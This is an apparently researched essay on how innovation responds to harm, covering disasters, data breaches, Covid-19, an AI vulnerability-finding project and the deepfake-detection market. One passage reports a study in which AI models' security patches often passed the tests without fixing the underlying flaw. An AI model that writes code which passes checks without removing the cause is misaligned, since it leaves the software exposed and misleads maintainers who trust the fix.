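| Approximate change in patents per 1,000 deaths | Quake-proof buildings | Earthquake detection | Flood control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the disaster | 1.5% | 1.3% | 21.4% |
| 1 year later | (0.8%) | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| 2 years later | (2.4%) | (−0.7%) | 31.2% |
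| 3 years later | (1.2%) | (−0.3%) | (12.0%) |
| 4 years later | (4.7%) | (−5.5%) | (1.1%) |
| 5 years later | 8.0% | (−10.4%) | (9.6%) |
| Sum | 18.7% | (−14.7%) | 88.4% |

Detection patents rose in the year of the earthquake and the year after, but the earthquake had no clear effect on them after that. Inventors may already have had designs waiting, as they probably did with solar energy in 1973, which would explain why the response was so quick and short. Patents on quake-proof buildings rose most in the fifth year. Miao and Popp suggest that governments revise building codes after a severe earthquake, which gives builders a lasting reason to want better designs. If so, part of the apparent market response is a response to regulation. Beyond five years, the effects of a disaster were mostly too weak to detect.

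Innovation in flood control responded faster than innovation in energy technology. About three quarters of the measured response came by the second year after a flood, whereas energy inventors had completed less than half of their response by the second year of a lasting price rise.

The size of the flood effect is much less certain than its direction. Few rich countries ever lose 1,000 people to floods in a year. Between 1970 and 2009, floods killed an average of about 36 people a year in the United States, just over one in the United Kingdom and about 950 in China. Miao (2015) revised the study in a dissertation, *Climate Change Adaptation, Natural Hazard Mitigation, and Innovative Responses*, using 28 countries, better rainfall instruments and a longer window for floods. The earthquake estimate hardly changed, at 18.2 per cent, but the flood estimate rose from 88 to nearly 300 per cent.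 The earthquake estimate also has a weakness, because Japan accounts for 86 per cent of the quake-proof building patents in the sample. In their 2014 article, Miao and Popp kept the general conclusion that disasters lead to more protective innovation, to a degree that varies with the disaster and the technology.

Inventors as a group reacted mainly to disasters in their own country. In the 2013 paper, flood deaths in other countries had about a ninth of the effect of the same number at home. Earthquake deaths abroad were associated with slightly fewer patents on quake-proof buildings, a result that Miao and Popp thought might reflect some factor they had left out. Governments sometimes learn from disasters abroad, though. The Netherlands reassessed its whole risk management policy soon after Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana in 2005.

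### Damage adds to innovation that is already under way

Miao and Popp concluded that people learn from disasters but adapt only in reaction to them. They therefore thought private firms were unlikely to develop ways of adapting to climate change before it had done harm, and that public research funding might be justified to start that work sooner.

Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. They compared each country with itself over time, which removes whatever level of patenting the country keeps up every year. Japanese firms, for example, have good reason to work on quake-proof buildings even in quiet years, because the risk of earthquakes there is well known. Some innovation therefore comes before the damage, but this method can't count that steady effort as a response to risk. It does show that a new disaster brings additional patents, which would not happen if people had already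 judged the danger correctly and kept it in mind.

Miao also suggested that people adapt less readily to slow changes, such as rising seas, because it takes longer to notice them. Even so, Long and Wang found in *From Heat to High-Tech* that rising temperatures also redirect innovation towards technologies that help societies adapt. Ordinary fraud may grow gradually too, with an occasional case as large as Arup's drawing attention to it. Waiting to learn from such a case is tolerable if the early losses are bearable, but not for rare kinds of misuse whose first instance could be catastrophic.

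Innovation that arrives after one disaster can still help in the next. In a separate chapter, Miao compared earthquakes around the world and found fewer deaths in countries that had more patents on quake-proof buildings and more experience of earthquakes. The benefit was much larger in rich countries, probably because they can afford to put the knowledge to use. Other differences between the countries may explain part of these results.

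Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry measured the benefit more directly for farming in *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?* (2023). They found that US agricultural innovation had shifted towards the crops that extreme heat threatened most, but offset only part of the damage. This agrees with Christian's theoretical result for price rises.

### Who responds, and who stops inventing

Inventors may respond weakly to foreign disasters because they need to see the damage for themselves, or because most of their customers are at home. *Innovation as Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Li, 2017) could separate these explanations better by studying American states from 1977 to 2005, since an inventor in Ohio can sell flood barriers in Louisiana under the same patent law and with few trade barriers. Li found that $1 billion of flood damage anywhere in the country led to about 35 per cent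 more flood patents in an average state over the next five years. Damage in other states had a clear effect, and damage in the inventor's own state had no reliable additional effect. Droughts showed the same national pattern.

Earthquake patents responded more to local damage. Li suggests this may be because the market is small and concentrated in a few states, and because local inventors can learn about earthquakes more easily. Overall, Li's results suggest that the reach of the market matters more than distance. If that is true of digital fraud, a developer in one country might respond quickly to losses in another, because software is easy to sell abroad.

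The percentages in Li's study represent small numbers of inventions. Li's search found only 113 American flood patents in 29 years, or about four a year. At that rate, $1 billion of damage produced roughly one additional patent nationwide.

Personal experience of disasters does seem to increase innovation in some fields. In *Inventors' Personal Experience of Natural Disasters and Green Innovation*, Keding and Ritterrath (2025) matched the home addresses of French and German inventors to disasters. One more disaster raised green patents by 8.2 per cent on average, and by 24 per cent five years afterwards, with no large effect on inventors in nearby regions. Changed profit expectations appear to explain much of this increase. German firms in affected areas were slightly more likely to say they expected customers to want green products and governments to regulate. The effect on patents was also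 stronger in competitive industries, where a firm has more to gain from offering something different.

These inventors' patents on cutting emissions rose by 8.4 per cent, but their patents on adapting to climate change, such as flood protection, rose by only 4.4 per cent. For AI misuse, the equivalent of cutting emissions might be research that makes generators harder to abuse, which a count of detection tools would not include.

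Although disasters can encourage innovation, they discourage it at the firms they strike. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Natural disasters and corporate innovation*, followed 4,443 American firms through 41 disasters that each caused more than $1 billion of damage. Affected firms filed 6.39 per cent fewer patents, other inventors cited their patents less, and the decline lasted for up to three years. The decline was worse at firms already short of finance. More inventors left affected firms and fewer joined.

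The losses can last much longer for a whole area. Kruttli, Stoffman and Watugala (2025), in *Two Centuries of U.S. Innovation*, studied 64 major hurricanes using about 12 million American patents. In counties where a hurricane made landfall, yearly patenting was up to ten percentage points lower than elsewhere for close to a decade, and the counties never made up the shortfall. Firms with several sites moved some of the work. If a hurricane struck half of the places where a firm produced patents, it raised its patent output in the other half by up to 8.5 per cent.

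Kruttli and colleagues also cite earlier research on hurricanes that found small, temporary increases in patents mentioning hurricanes or storms. County records covering nearly 120 years show that local patents mentioning hurricanes rose by about 5 per cent for a single year after an average damaging hurricane. But seventeen years after the storm, local patents of all kinds were still about 5 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

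Both effects can occur together because protective patents are a small part of the total. Suppose inventors in a region normally file 1,000 patents a year, 10 of them for flood protection. After a flood, protective patents rise by 20 per cent and all others fall by 6 per cent, so the region gains two flood patents and loses about 59 others. Patenting would therefore appear to rise markedly in a study of flood control but fall in a study of the region's firms.

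The firms that suffer the damage are also often different from those that invent the protection. Inventors elsewhere gain customers when victims lose money and staff. But a severe loss can increase a victim's need for protection while reducing its ability to pay for it.

### Covid-19 and the science that came before it

Covid-19 produced the fastest response of any case here. Matt Clancy's newsletter review of the evidence, *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, reports that the number of new clinical trials for all diseases rose sharply once the scale of the pandemic became clear, and that Covid-19 trials made up nearly all of the increase. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in Western countries less than a year after scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus.

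Innovation in remote work also moved quickly. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues searched American patent applications for terms such as "telework" and "video chat", and found that the share related to remote work jumped after the pandemic began. This is about as close as the evidence comes to a response to demand alone, because no government had to promise to buy these inventions. Millions of people suddenly needed to work from home, and developers could improve existing technology and sell it at once.

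Demand did much less to advance drug treatments, although they were needed at least as urgently. Most of the new trials tested existing drugs against the new disease, and most of those drugs failed. Researchers could start quickly because they already knew the drugs were reasonably safe, but nobody had good reason to expect any particular one to work.

The vaccines succeeded because they drew on decades of fundamental research. Clancy notes that efforts to turn this research into treatments had begun before the pandemic. The emergency sped up the last stages of this work, so counting the lag from early 2020 makes the process look far shorter than it was.

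The comparison suggests looking at what researchers already know how to do when losses from AI misuse begin to rise. Callback rules and cryptographic signatures rest on old, well-understood methods. A detector that can recognise the output of any future generator may be more like the missing Covid-19 drug, because strong demand can attract funding for many attempts without making any of them succeed.

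### Paying for a defence before it exists

Governments also ordered vaccine doses in bulk during 2020, before the trials had finished. An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if someone develops a version that works. It removes one of a firm's main worries in an emergency, that demand will disappear before the product is ready. It also protects the firm from a buyer who waits until the research is complete and then insists on a low price.

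The vaccines had strong demand, mature science and large public orders all at once, so we can't tell from their speed how much the orders contributed. Amy Finkelstein came closer to isolating the effect of money in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004). Finkelstein found that when changes in American health policy made vaccines against particular diseases more profitable, companies began more clinical trials of new vaccines against those diseases. There had been no sudden outbreak to frighten people, so research can increase before new damage occurs if a buyer can credibly promise to pay.

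Large orders can also speed up production and the spread of good methods. Clancy describes how President Roosevelt set a target in 1940 of 50,000 military aircraft over the war, which many economists thought impossible. American factories eventually built 100,000 in one year. On average, manufacturers became more productive when they received more orders, and those with the least spare capacity improved the most. Much of the gain came from production lines and other techniques already proven in other industries, so the orders encouraged the spread of existing methods at least as much as invention.

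The investment condition shows both the appeal and the danger of advance purchase for misuse defence. In the earlier example, the firm abandoned a £15 million project because its detector would last only two years, giving an expected return of £12 million. If the government promised to pay £60 million for a working detector, the same 30 per cent chance of success would give an expected return of £18 million, enough for the firm to go ahead.

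But the government would now have to pay the firm £60 million even if attackers defeated the detector a month after delivery. It could shift some of that risk back to the firm by paying in yearly instalments, each conditional on the detector passing a test against the latest generators. This would give the firm a reason to keep improving the detector, as tradable permits did for the makers of scrubbers. It would also make the promise worth less to the firm, so the government might have to offer more than £60 million.

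### A danger that responds to the defence

Earthquakes do not adapt to defences. A brace that protects a building this year should protect it from a similar earthquake in thirty years, so T, the useful life of the invention, is long. Viruses do change, and manufacturers had to update the first Covid-19 vaccines because new variants partly escaped the immunity those vaccines gave. But a virus changes through mutation and selection, whereas a fraudster can buy a detector, test fakes against it in private and use only those that pass.

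Unlike strengthening a building against earthquakes, defending against crime can also move the harm elsewhere. Strict checks at one bank, for example, may send criminals to another. The bank that pays for the checks would then reduce its own losses by more than it reduces society's.

Miao and Popp mention the "levee effect", in which people who live behind a flood barrier come to believe it will hold back every future flood. Unlike a river, a criminal can exploit this kind of confidence by making a fake that passes the one check the victim trusts.

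The same difference makes it harder to measure how well defences against misuse work. Miao and Popp could use magnitude as an instrument because earthquakes don't depend on what people have built. Attackers choose their targets and methods partly based on the defences, so their activity provides no obvious equivalent instrument. If recorded fraud falls after a new defensive tool spreads, the tool may have worked, or attackers may have switched to a method that nobody is counting yet.

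## Companies under cyberattack: what they do after a breach

Cyberattack is the closest to AI misuse of the dangers that economists have studied closely, because the attackers adapt to the defence. Much of the harm also falls on people outside the company, such as customers whose records it held. There is also a fair amount of evidence, because from 2003 onwards one American state after another required companies to tell people when someone had accessed their personal data without authorisation. Researchers can therefore date thousands of breaches and see what the companies did next.

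A company under threat can invent a new defence, buy an existing one (by hiring security staff, for instance) or apply someone else's published fix to a known weakness. Strictly speaking, only invention is induced innovation. Buying and repairing are forms of diffusion, the spread of existing defences, and may protect more people. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because they measure different responses.

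### Do companies at risk invent new defences?

The most direct test comes from a study that has changed substantially between drafts. In the March 2024 draft, *Data Risk, Firm Growth and Innovation*, Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2024) followed US listed companies from 2000 to 2022. They scored each company's risk by how closely the description of risks in its annual regulatory filing matched the language breached companies had used in the year before their breaches. They compared this score with the company's patents a year later, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

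They report that when a company's score rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, its patents rose by about 7 per cent. Their printed formula gives 6 per cent, and the estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard. The increase came mostly from "AI-intensive" companies, which file AI patents or describe their business in similar terms to companies that do. By the same formula, patents rose by about 10 per cent at these companies and 5 per cent at the others. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the comparison gives no evidence that the other companies invented less.

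A link between risk and patents could also arise because inventive companies have more data worth stealing. Mihet and colleagues therefore used the notification laws as a natural experiment. The laws made a breach more costly to the company that suffered it, and states adopted them at different times, from California in 2003 to Alabama and South Dakota in 2018. Individual companies did not choose when their state adopted one. After a state adopted a law, AI-intensive companies based there patented more, and this time the other companies patented less. But patents on security itself did not reliably increase until several years later, perhaps because so few companies file any.

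The December 2024 draft, *Data Innovation Complementarity and Firm Growth*, uses different measures and reaches partly different results. Fedyk, Gomes and colleagues (2024) dropped the risk score and the AI label. They sorted companies by how much each company's security inventors also worked on its other inventions, and compared the top quarter with the rest. They put the top group's gain after the laws at about 20 citation-weighted patents in the introduction, but at about 10 a year in the results. Both figures are large next to the average of 17 a year for all companies in the sample. The other companies lost one or two, and under one of the two methods that loss is no longer statistically significant.

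Security patents now rise as well, by up to 5 a year in the top group, compared with an average of about 1 across the whole sample. Fedyk and colleagues mention this result without giving detailed figures. In a newer abstract, which keeps the working paper's original 2023 number, Mihet, Fedyk and colleagues (2023) narrow the claim again, saying that companies gain only if they have built security expertise into the rest of their research beyond a certain threshold.

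Companies that already employed security inventors responded most, and that finding still holds. Dugoua and Gerarden found much the same in clean energy, where most of the response to higher prices came from people already in the field. The evidence that other companies invented less is now weak, and the later drafts no longer include a test of whether using AI made the difference.

The surviving result also has a weakness, because a company enters the top group based on its own recent patents, can enter after the law has passed, and then stays in it. The companies that seem to respond may therefore include too many whose patenting was about to grow anyway. On the other hand, many companies do business in several states and would have been affected by other states' laws before their home state adopted one, which probably makes the estimates too low.

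Much of the additional invention went into other products. Both drafts give the example of Amazon, which developed a way to send payment details securely and then built its "1-Click" ordering on it. Appropriability, a company's ability to profit from its own inventions, was high because Amazon could recover the cost of its security research by selling more books. A company that sells only a fraud detector has no other product whose sales could cover its research costs.

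In *Corporate Innovation in the Cyber Age*, Lattanzio and Ma offer a less encouraging explanation of why patents rise with cyber risk. They measured risk by searching annual filings from 2001 to 2018 for security terms, and found that a one standard deviation rise in risk went with 6.04 per cent more patents, almost exactly what the formula in the other study gives. But research investment did not rise with risk. Companies seem to have patented inventions they would once have kept secret, because a patent still gives its owner a legal claim after a thief has copied the plans.

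They also filed sooner, cutting the average time to a patent by 8.32 per cent. The published version, *Cybersecurity risk and corporate innovation* (2023), describes the resulting patents as simpler and reports a significant fall in the return on research. The earlier version puts that fall at 0.75 per cent. Lattanzio and Ma explain in *Corporate Innovation in the Age of Cyber Threats*, a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that patenting so much reveals to competitors what a company is working on and makes it cheaper for them to follow.

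If they are right, these patents reflect a change in how companies protect ordinary inventions, not the creation or purchase of security tools. But Mihet and colleagues found that research spending increased by about 3 per cent as risk rose, so the two teams disagree about whether companies did any additional research.

Research publicised by Bocconi University found, in contrast, that companies become more secretive about their inventions after a breach, especially if the thieves obtained personal details such as employees' passwords. The two findings can both be true because the earlier one concerns companies that fear a breach rather than those that have had one. Given both, patent counts are a poor guide to invention in security.

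### Hiring staff, cutting research and updating software

The quickest measured response to a breach is advertising for staff. In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched about 200 million American online job advertisements from 2010 to 2020 with more than 1,800 breaches. They compared breached companies with others, before and after each announcement. A breach made a company about 2 percentage points more likely to advertise a security job in a given month, and the effect peaked three months after the announcement. Breaches of paper records had no such effect, which suggests that the digital breaches caused the increase.

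Companies that hire security staff after a breach are buying skills that already exist. The advertisements were mostly for people who detect and analyse threats, with less sign of hiring for prevention. The response was also small. In the six months after a breach, security job advertisements at the affected companies rose by 31 per cent, but their job advertisements overall rose by 26 per cent, so much of the increase was ordinary growth in hiring. The advertisements don't show security work given to outside contractors, so the true response may be larger.

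Companies also became about 2 percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers and public relations staff. According to an earlier abstract of the study, *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), they looked for public relations staff sooner than for security staff. Hiring shifted towards security when a breach attracted heavy news coverage and many online searches, but most breaches attract little attention. Bana and colleagues cite a review that found a breached company's share price typically fell by only 0.3 per cent, and briefly. A company may therefore see the risk clearly but lose too little money from a breach to change much.

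Companies appear to cut research spending after a breach. In *The Influence of Data Breach Disclosures on R&D*, Rana, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 355 US listed companies and 928 breaches disclosed between 2004 and 2024. In the two to five years after a disclosure, research spending fell by 3 cents per dollar of sales, compared with an average of 11 cents. They suggest that managers cut long-term, risky projects to reassure investors, and they found larger cuts at technology companies.

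Their more detailed results are hard to accept. For a company with average characteristics, their full set of estimates implies that the ratio of research spending falls by about 0.24, more than twice its starting level. That can't be right unless they rescaled the variables first. The simple estimate is more believable, but it covers research of every kind, so a company could have doubled its security research and still cut the total. The study does fit Le and colleagues' finding that companies struck by a natural disaster filed fewer patents.

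Repair should be the easiest response, because someone else has already done the research. Murciano-Goroff (2019) tested this in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* using web servers, the programs that deliver a company's website to visitors. Most servers report which version of the software they run, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, had saved those reports. Murciano-Goroff used them to track when 213,810 companies updated their software. Companies with older versions were more likely to suffer a breach.

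California's new notification law carried potentially large damages, but it barely changed how quickly companies based there updated their software. They ran software that was 1.8 to 2.8 per cent newer than it would otherwise have been, a gain of about ten days on software that was typically about a year and a half old. The thousand most popular websites gained about a month. Updates to the most widely used server program were free to download, but installing one could mean taking the website offline or rewriting parts of it.

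How a law is written also seems to matter, as it did for scrubbers. Murciano-Goroff cites a study by Miller and Tucker, which found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states that excused companies from reporting the loss of encrypted data. The exemption rewarded encryption, which makes stolen records harder to use but doesn't prevent the theft.

Breach disclosure laws may have helped customers more than they improved companies' defences. Romanosky and colleagues found that identity theft fell by an average of 6.1 per cent after states adopted them. Greenwood and Vaaler, cited by Bana and colleagues, found no fall in the number or size of breaches. Both results could hold if people watch their bank accounts more carefully after learning that a company has lost their data.

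### Does AI make the old lags obsolete?

The lags measured so far come from years when people did nearly all the research. If an AI model can now do in days what took a laboratory a year, Popp's average lag of nearly five years between a price change and a patent may be a poor guide to how soon defences against misuse will arrive. This objection is serious, and the slow pace of innovation in the 1970s doesn't answer it.

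Software flaws provide a good test, because AI already does much of the search for them. On one academic benchmark, language models went from finding under 20 per cent of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to let security researchers use its strongest models to find and fix flaws. It keeps a public ledger of the flaws found in open-source software, which anyone may use and teams of maintainers look after. Patrick Garrity compared two versions of the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by the security company VulnCheck.

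| Anthropic's ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 | +174 |

In under two months, the models and their users added nearly 12,000 findings, while maintainers' recorded fixes rose by 15. Poireault's (2026) Infosecurity Magazine article, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the public findings. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, there were 5,276. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these, or about 4 per cent, while 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but had no recorded fix, and 193 were still waiting to be sent. Poireault gives a figure of under 0.5 per cent because the article compares the fixes with all 37,966 findings, most of which Anthropic had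 not yet made public. On that basis, the figure should be nearly 0.6 per cent.

The ledger probably understates how much maintainers have repaired. Garrity's separate search of public records found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use the models on their own products, and that those fixes never appear in the ledger. Cornelißen thinks part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures.

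The findings may also be unreliable. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the first 34 examined, 19 described no real security flaw, six described minor ones and nine were still undecided. Rejecting a false report takes time that the maintainer could have spent on a true one. AI can therefore shorten the search for flaws while lengthening one part of the lag, the time it takes to recognize which dangers are real.

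Checking was already the slow step at Anthropic. By October, the company had reviewed by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". It then released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. This gets reports to willing maintainers sooner, but shifts much of the checking to people who may have less time for it than Anthropic's staff.

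AI might eventually do the repairs too. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, mid-2026) tested how well two leading models could repair six serious, complicated flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom produced a complete repair. They often closed only some of the openings, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and models have been improving fast enough that this result may not last. For now, a maintainer who accepts such a repair without checking it may wrongly believe the problem is solved.

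Companies that own their code may do better, although we can't tell from the ledger how much better. Microsoft, for example, pays engineers to maintain its products and loses customers if those products are unsafe, while an open-source maintainer may have no customers or paid staff. AI probably speeds up the whole process only where someone has the staff and a reason to act on what it finds.

Even Microsoft's fixes protect nobody until customers install them. The credit-rating company Moody's found that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to an October 2026 headline in Infosecurity Magazine. Outside pressure may do little to speed this up, judging by the web servers Murciano-Goroff studied. AI could help by testing whether an update will break a company's other software, but someone at the company still has to decide that installing it is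 worth the interruption.

Most flaws never lead to an attack. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or about 0.5 per cent. But the same share of the 93,450 flaws catalogued in 2026 by early November would be more than 400 exploited flaws.

Because attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, defenders could prevent most of the damage by fixing those first, if they could tell which ones they were. Garrity treats the low share among the flaws Anthropic found as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders found the flaws before attackers did, which was the purpose of the project.

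On this evidence, AI has greatly sped up research, at least for finding flaws, but has so far sped up checking, repair and installation much less. Faster research would not have saved time against fraud like the one at Arup, where the defence the company needed was a phone call.

A shorter research stage can still prevent much harm. In the earlier illustration, losses doubled every year and totalled £630 million over the six years before the tool was widely used. If AI cuts the one-year research stage by 90 per cent and changes nothing else, the process takes 5.1 years and losses total about £340 million. Cutting the year of product development by 90 per cent as well shortens the process to 4.2 years and reduces losses to about £180 million.

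But attackers can use AI too. If it makes them productive enough that losses triple each year instead of doubling, the total after 4.2 years is about £560 million, which cancels most of the benefit of faster research.

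## Deepfake defence since 2017: research, firms and funding against the growth of misuse

Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered images, video and audio that imitate real people. Reddit users posted the first ones in 2017, putting female celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers, according to Discover's *Deepfakes*. Governments, technology companies and start-ups have all worked on defences since then. To judge whether their response was proportionate, we need to know how fast misuse grew, but the published figures on that are poor.

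### What victims reported losing

The closest thing to an official loss figure comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million. They accounted for 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. These are expensive with or without AI, costing victims an average of about $118,500 across all cases, so the higher average for AI-related complaints doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. Romero-Moreno puts the average loss from deepfake fraud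 above $500,000, but that figure comes from a security company's blog and may reflect only the large corporate cases that make the news.

According to Shadow AI Watch, the FBI identifies AI-related complaints from what victims write, including keywords, and told The Register that the true number could be higher. Victims who never realised that a voice was cloned won't mention AI, so the most convincing fakes are the most likely to go uncounted. Some victims of ordinary fraud may wrongly blame AI, but this is probably less common.

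The Consumer Federation of America estimated losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so it probably applied the same allowance for unreported crime to both. This would correct for victims who didn't report the crime, but not for those who didn't realise AI was used.

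2025 was the first year the FBI published AI-related losses, so there is no earlier figure from which to measure a trend. Losses from all online crime rose by 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion. Even if all the AI-related losses were new since 2023, they would account for only about a tenth of that rise.

### Where the eight million came from

The most widely repeated evidence of growth is a pair of UK government figures: 500,000 deepfakes shared in 2023 and eight million in 2025. An early version appears in the government's undated case study *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, which was online by February 2025. The case study describes the eight million as "projected" and gives no source or method. In July 2025 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) still called the 2025 figure a projection.

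On 5 February 2026, the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* gave the figure as an estimate of what people had shared. Two weeks later, its *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* stated the figure as fact. Neither page mentions a count made in the meantime.

Industry sources don't supply one either. In Fortune (2025), the computer scientist Siwei Lyu credited both figures to DeepStrike, a cybersecurity company, but Salivio (2026), in *Deepfake boom fuels relentless wave of celebrity scams*, describes DeepStrike's eight million as a projection too. Reality Defender, which sells detection software, credits the figures to the UK government and considers them small beside its own observations. Lyu's article also repeats a growth rate of nearly 900 per cent a year, which is inconsistent with those totals. Growth at that rate would have turned 500,000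 into about 50 million in two years, whereas a rise to eight million is sixteenfold, or 300 per cent a year.

The 500,000 probably began as a forecast as well. In May 2023, *Deepfaking it* (Ulmer and Tong, 2023) reported an estimate by DeepMedia, a company developing detection tools, that people would share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media that year. The UK's starting figure is the same, although the UK government doesn't name DeepMedia as its source. If DeepMedia is the source, the baseline came from a company with a commercial interest in detection, seven months before the year ended.

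DeepTrace, a firm that monitored deepfakes, counted 7,964 deepfake videos online in 2018 and more than 14,698 in 2019, according to ISACA's *The Rise of Deepfakes*. Discover reports a later count of 49,081 by the monitoring firm Sensity, with the number doubling nearly every six months. Doubling every six months for two years gives a sixteenfold rise, exactly the ratio between 500,000 and eight million. Someone may have produced the eight million figure by extending the old trend from the DeepMedia forecast. No source describes the calculation, so this is a guess, but if it is right, the figure contains no information about what happened in 2024 or 2025.

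Misuse has almost certainly grown all the same, because fakes became much cheaper to make. DeepMedia told Ulmer and Tong that cloning a voice had cost $10,000 in computing until late 2022, and that start-ups were offering it for a few dollars by May 2023. This drop in attackers' costs gives criminals a reason to make more fakes, but defenders can't use it to work out how much money a new tool would save them.

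### What a sixteenfold rise would predict

If the sixteenfold rise were real and affected inventors as a rise in energy prices does, deepfake defence's share of patents would eventually reach about 2.7 times its old level (16^0.354, using Popp's long-run elasticity of 0.354).

Little of that increase would come within two years. At the gradual rate of adjustment Popp estimated, a signal that jumped sixteenfold at once and stayed there would raise the share to 1.36 times its old level in the second year, 1.8 times in the fifth and 2.3 times in the tenth. If the signal had instead quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, the share in 2025 would be only 27 per cent above its starting level. A modest rise in defensive patents by 2025 would therefore not show that inventors had ignored the danger.

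The eventual figure is also very uncertain. Ley and colleagues found elasticities from 0.15 to 0.68, which would put it anywhere from 1.5 to 6.6 times the old level. Energy prices also rose by far less than sixteenfold during the years Popp studied, so the calculation applies his estimate far outside the conditions that produced it.

The larger problem is that a count of fakes is not a price. A factory owner knows what a tonne of fuel costs and can work out what a more efficient furnace would save. Nobody can do the same with a count of deepfakes, because it doesn't show how many of them cause a loss, how large the loss is or who bears it. The amount that matters to an inventor is closer to

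number of fakes × share that cause a loss × average loss × share of the loss that falls on possible buyers

and the first term can rise steeply while the product hardly moves. In an invented example, criminals use one in every 1,000 of 500,000 fakes to defraud a company, at an average cost of £20,000. The companies' bill is £10 million. Two years later there are eight million fakes, but most of the new ones are jokes, advertisements and copies, and only one in 8,000 defrauds a company. The bill is now £20 million. The count has risen sixteenfold and the bill has doubled, so the predicted long-run increase in the patent share is 28 per cent instead of 167 per cent.

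This matters because about 98 per cent of deepfakes are pornographic, according to a European Commission figure cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service. At that rate, only about 160,000 of eight million deepfakes would not be pornographic. The people shown in pornographic deepfakes suffer serious harm, but few of them could buy a detection system.

Reported losses are closer to a price than the eight million figure is, so they are a better basis for predicting invention, although they too have gaps. If the 67 per cent rise in American losses from online crime were the signal, the same elasticity would imply a patent share 20 per cent higher in the long run, but only about 6 per cent higher in the second year, even if the whole rise had come at once. Most of those losses had no recorded link to AI, so the true signal for deepfake defence could be much stronger or weaker.

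### Firms and funding

The best survey of how private companies have responded is *Deepfake detection technology* (2026), a study of the detection market by a firm called PUBLIC. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned it in late 2024 and published it on 26 March 2026. The number of providers worldwide had grown by nearly 380 per cent since 2017, and 83 per cent of them were micro or small businesses, according to Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector*. Romero-Moreno's figures of 59 providers and £25 million average funding also come from the study. CoinGeek's *Early stage deepfake detection market on rise* adds that 23 of the 59 had their headquarters in the United States and seven in the UK as of 2025.

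A 380 per cent increase means 4.8 times as many firms. If the count of 59 is the end point of the same series, there were about 12 firms in 2017, and the number grew by about 22 per cent a year. Twelve is surprisingly many for the year deepfakes first appeared, so some of these firms presumably already worked on image forensics or identity checks and turned to deepfakes later. That would fit the evidence from clean energy and cybersecurity, where people already in the field supplied much of the response. If the researchers counted only firms that still existed in 2025, they missed any that had closed, which would make the growth look faster than it was.

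Average funding describes this market poorly because many of the providers are at the pre-seed or seed stage, the first rounds of outside investment, when companies usually raise far less than £25 million. A few large firms must therefore pull up the average. For example, if the 49 or so micro and small firms had raised £5 million each, the other ten would need an average of about £123 million to give the same overall figure. Some providers are not deepfake specialists, so part of their funding may have paid for other products.

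At CoinGeek's exchange rate, the 59 firms had raised about $2 billion between them. Romero-Moreno calls this funding, £25 million each, "meagre" beside the threat, but it is more than twice the AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025. That comparison overstates the funding relative to losses, because it sets several years of worldwide funding against one year of reported losses in one country. On the Consumer Federation's estimate of $6.3 billion, the funding would be less than a third of one year's American losses. The figures are too weak to show whether investors have neglected the field or put in enough.

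Investment in Britain's wider "safety tech" industry, which makes many kinds of online safety products, was falling while the government's figures for deepfakes were supposedly rising sharply. Safety tech companies raised £24 million in 15 deals in 2024, less than in the previous period, according to the UK government's *UK Safety Tech Sector*. The whole industry raised slightly less that year than the average detection provider had raised over its lifetime. But the number of medium-sized firms in the industry grew from 15 in 2023 to 27 in 2025.

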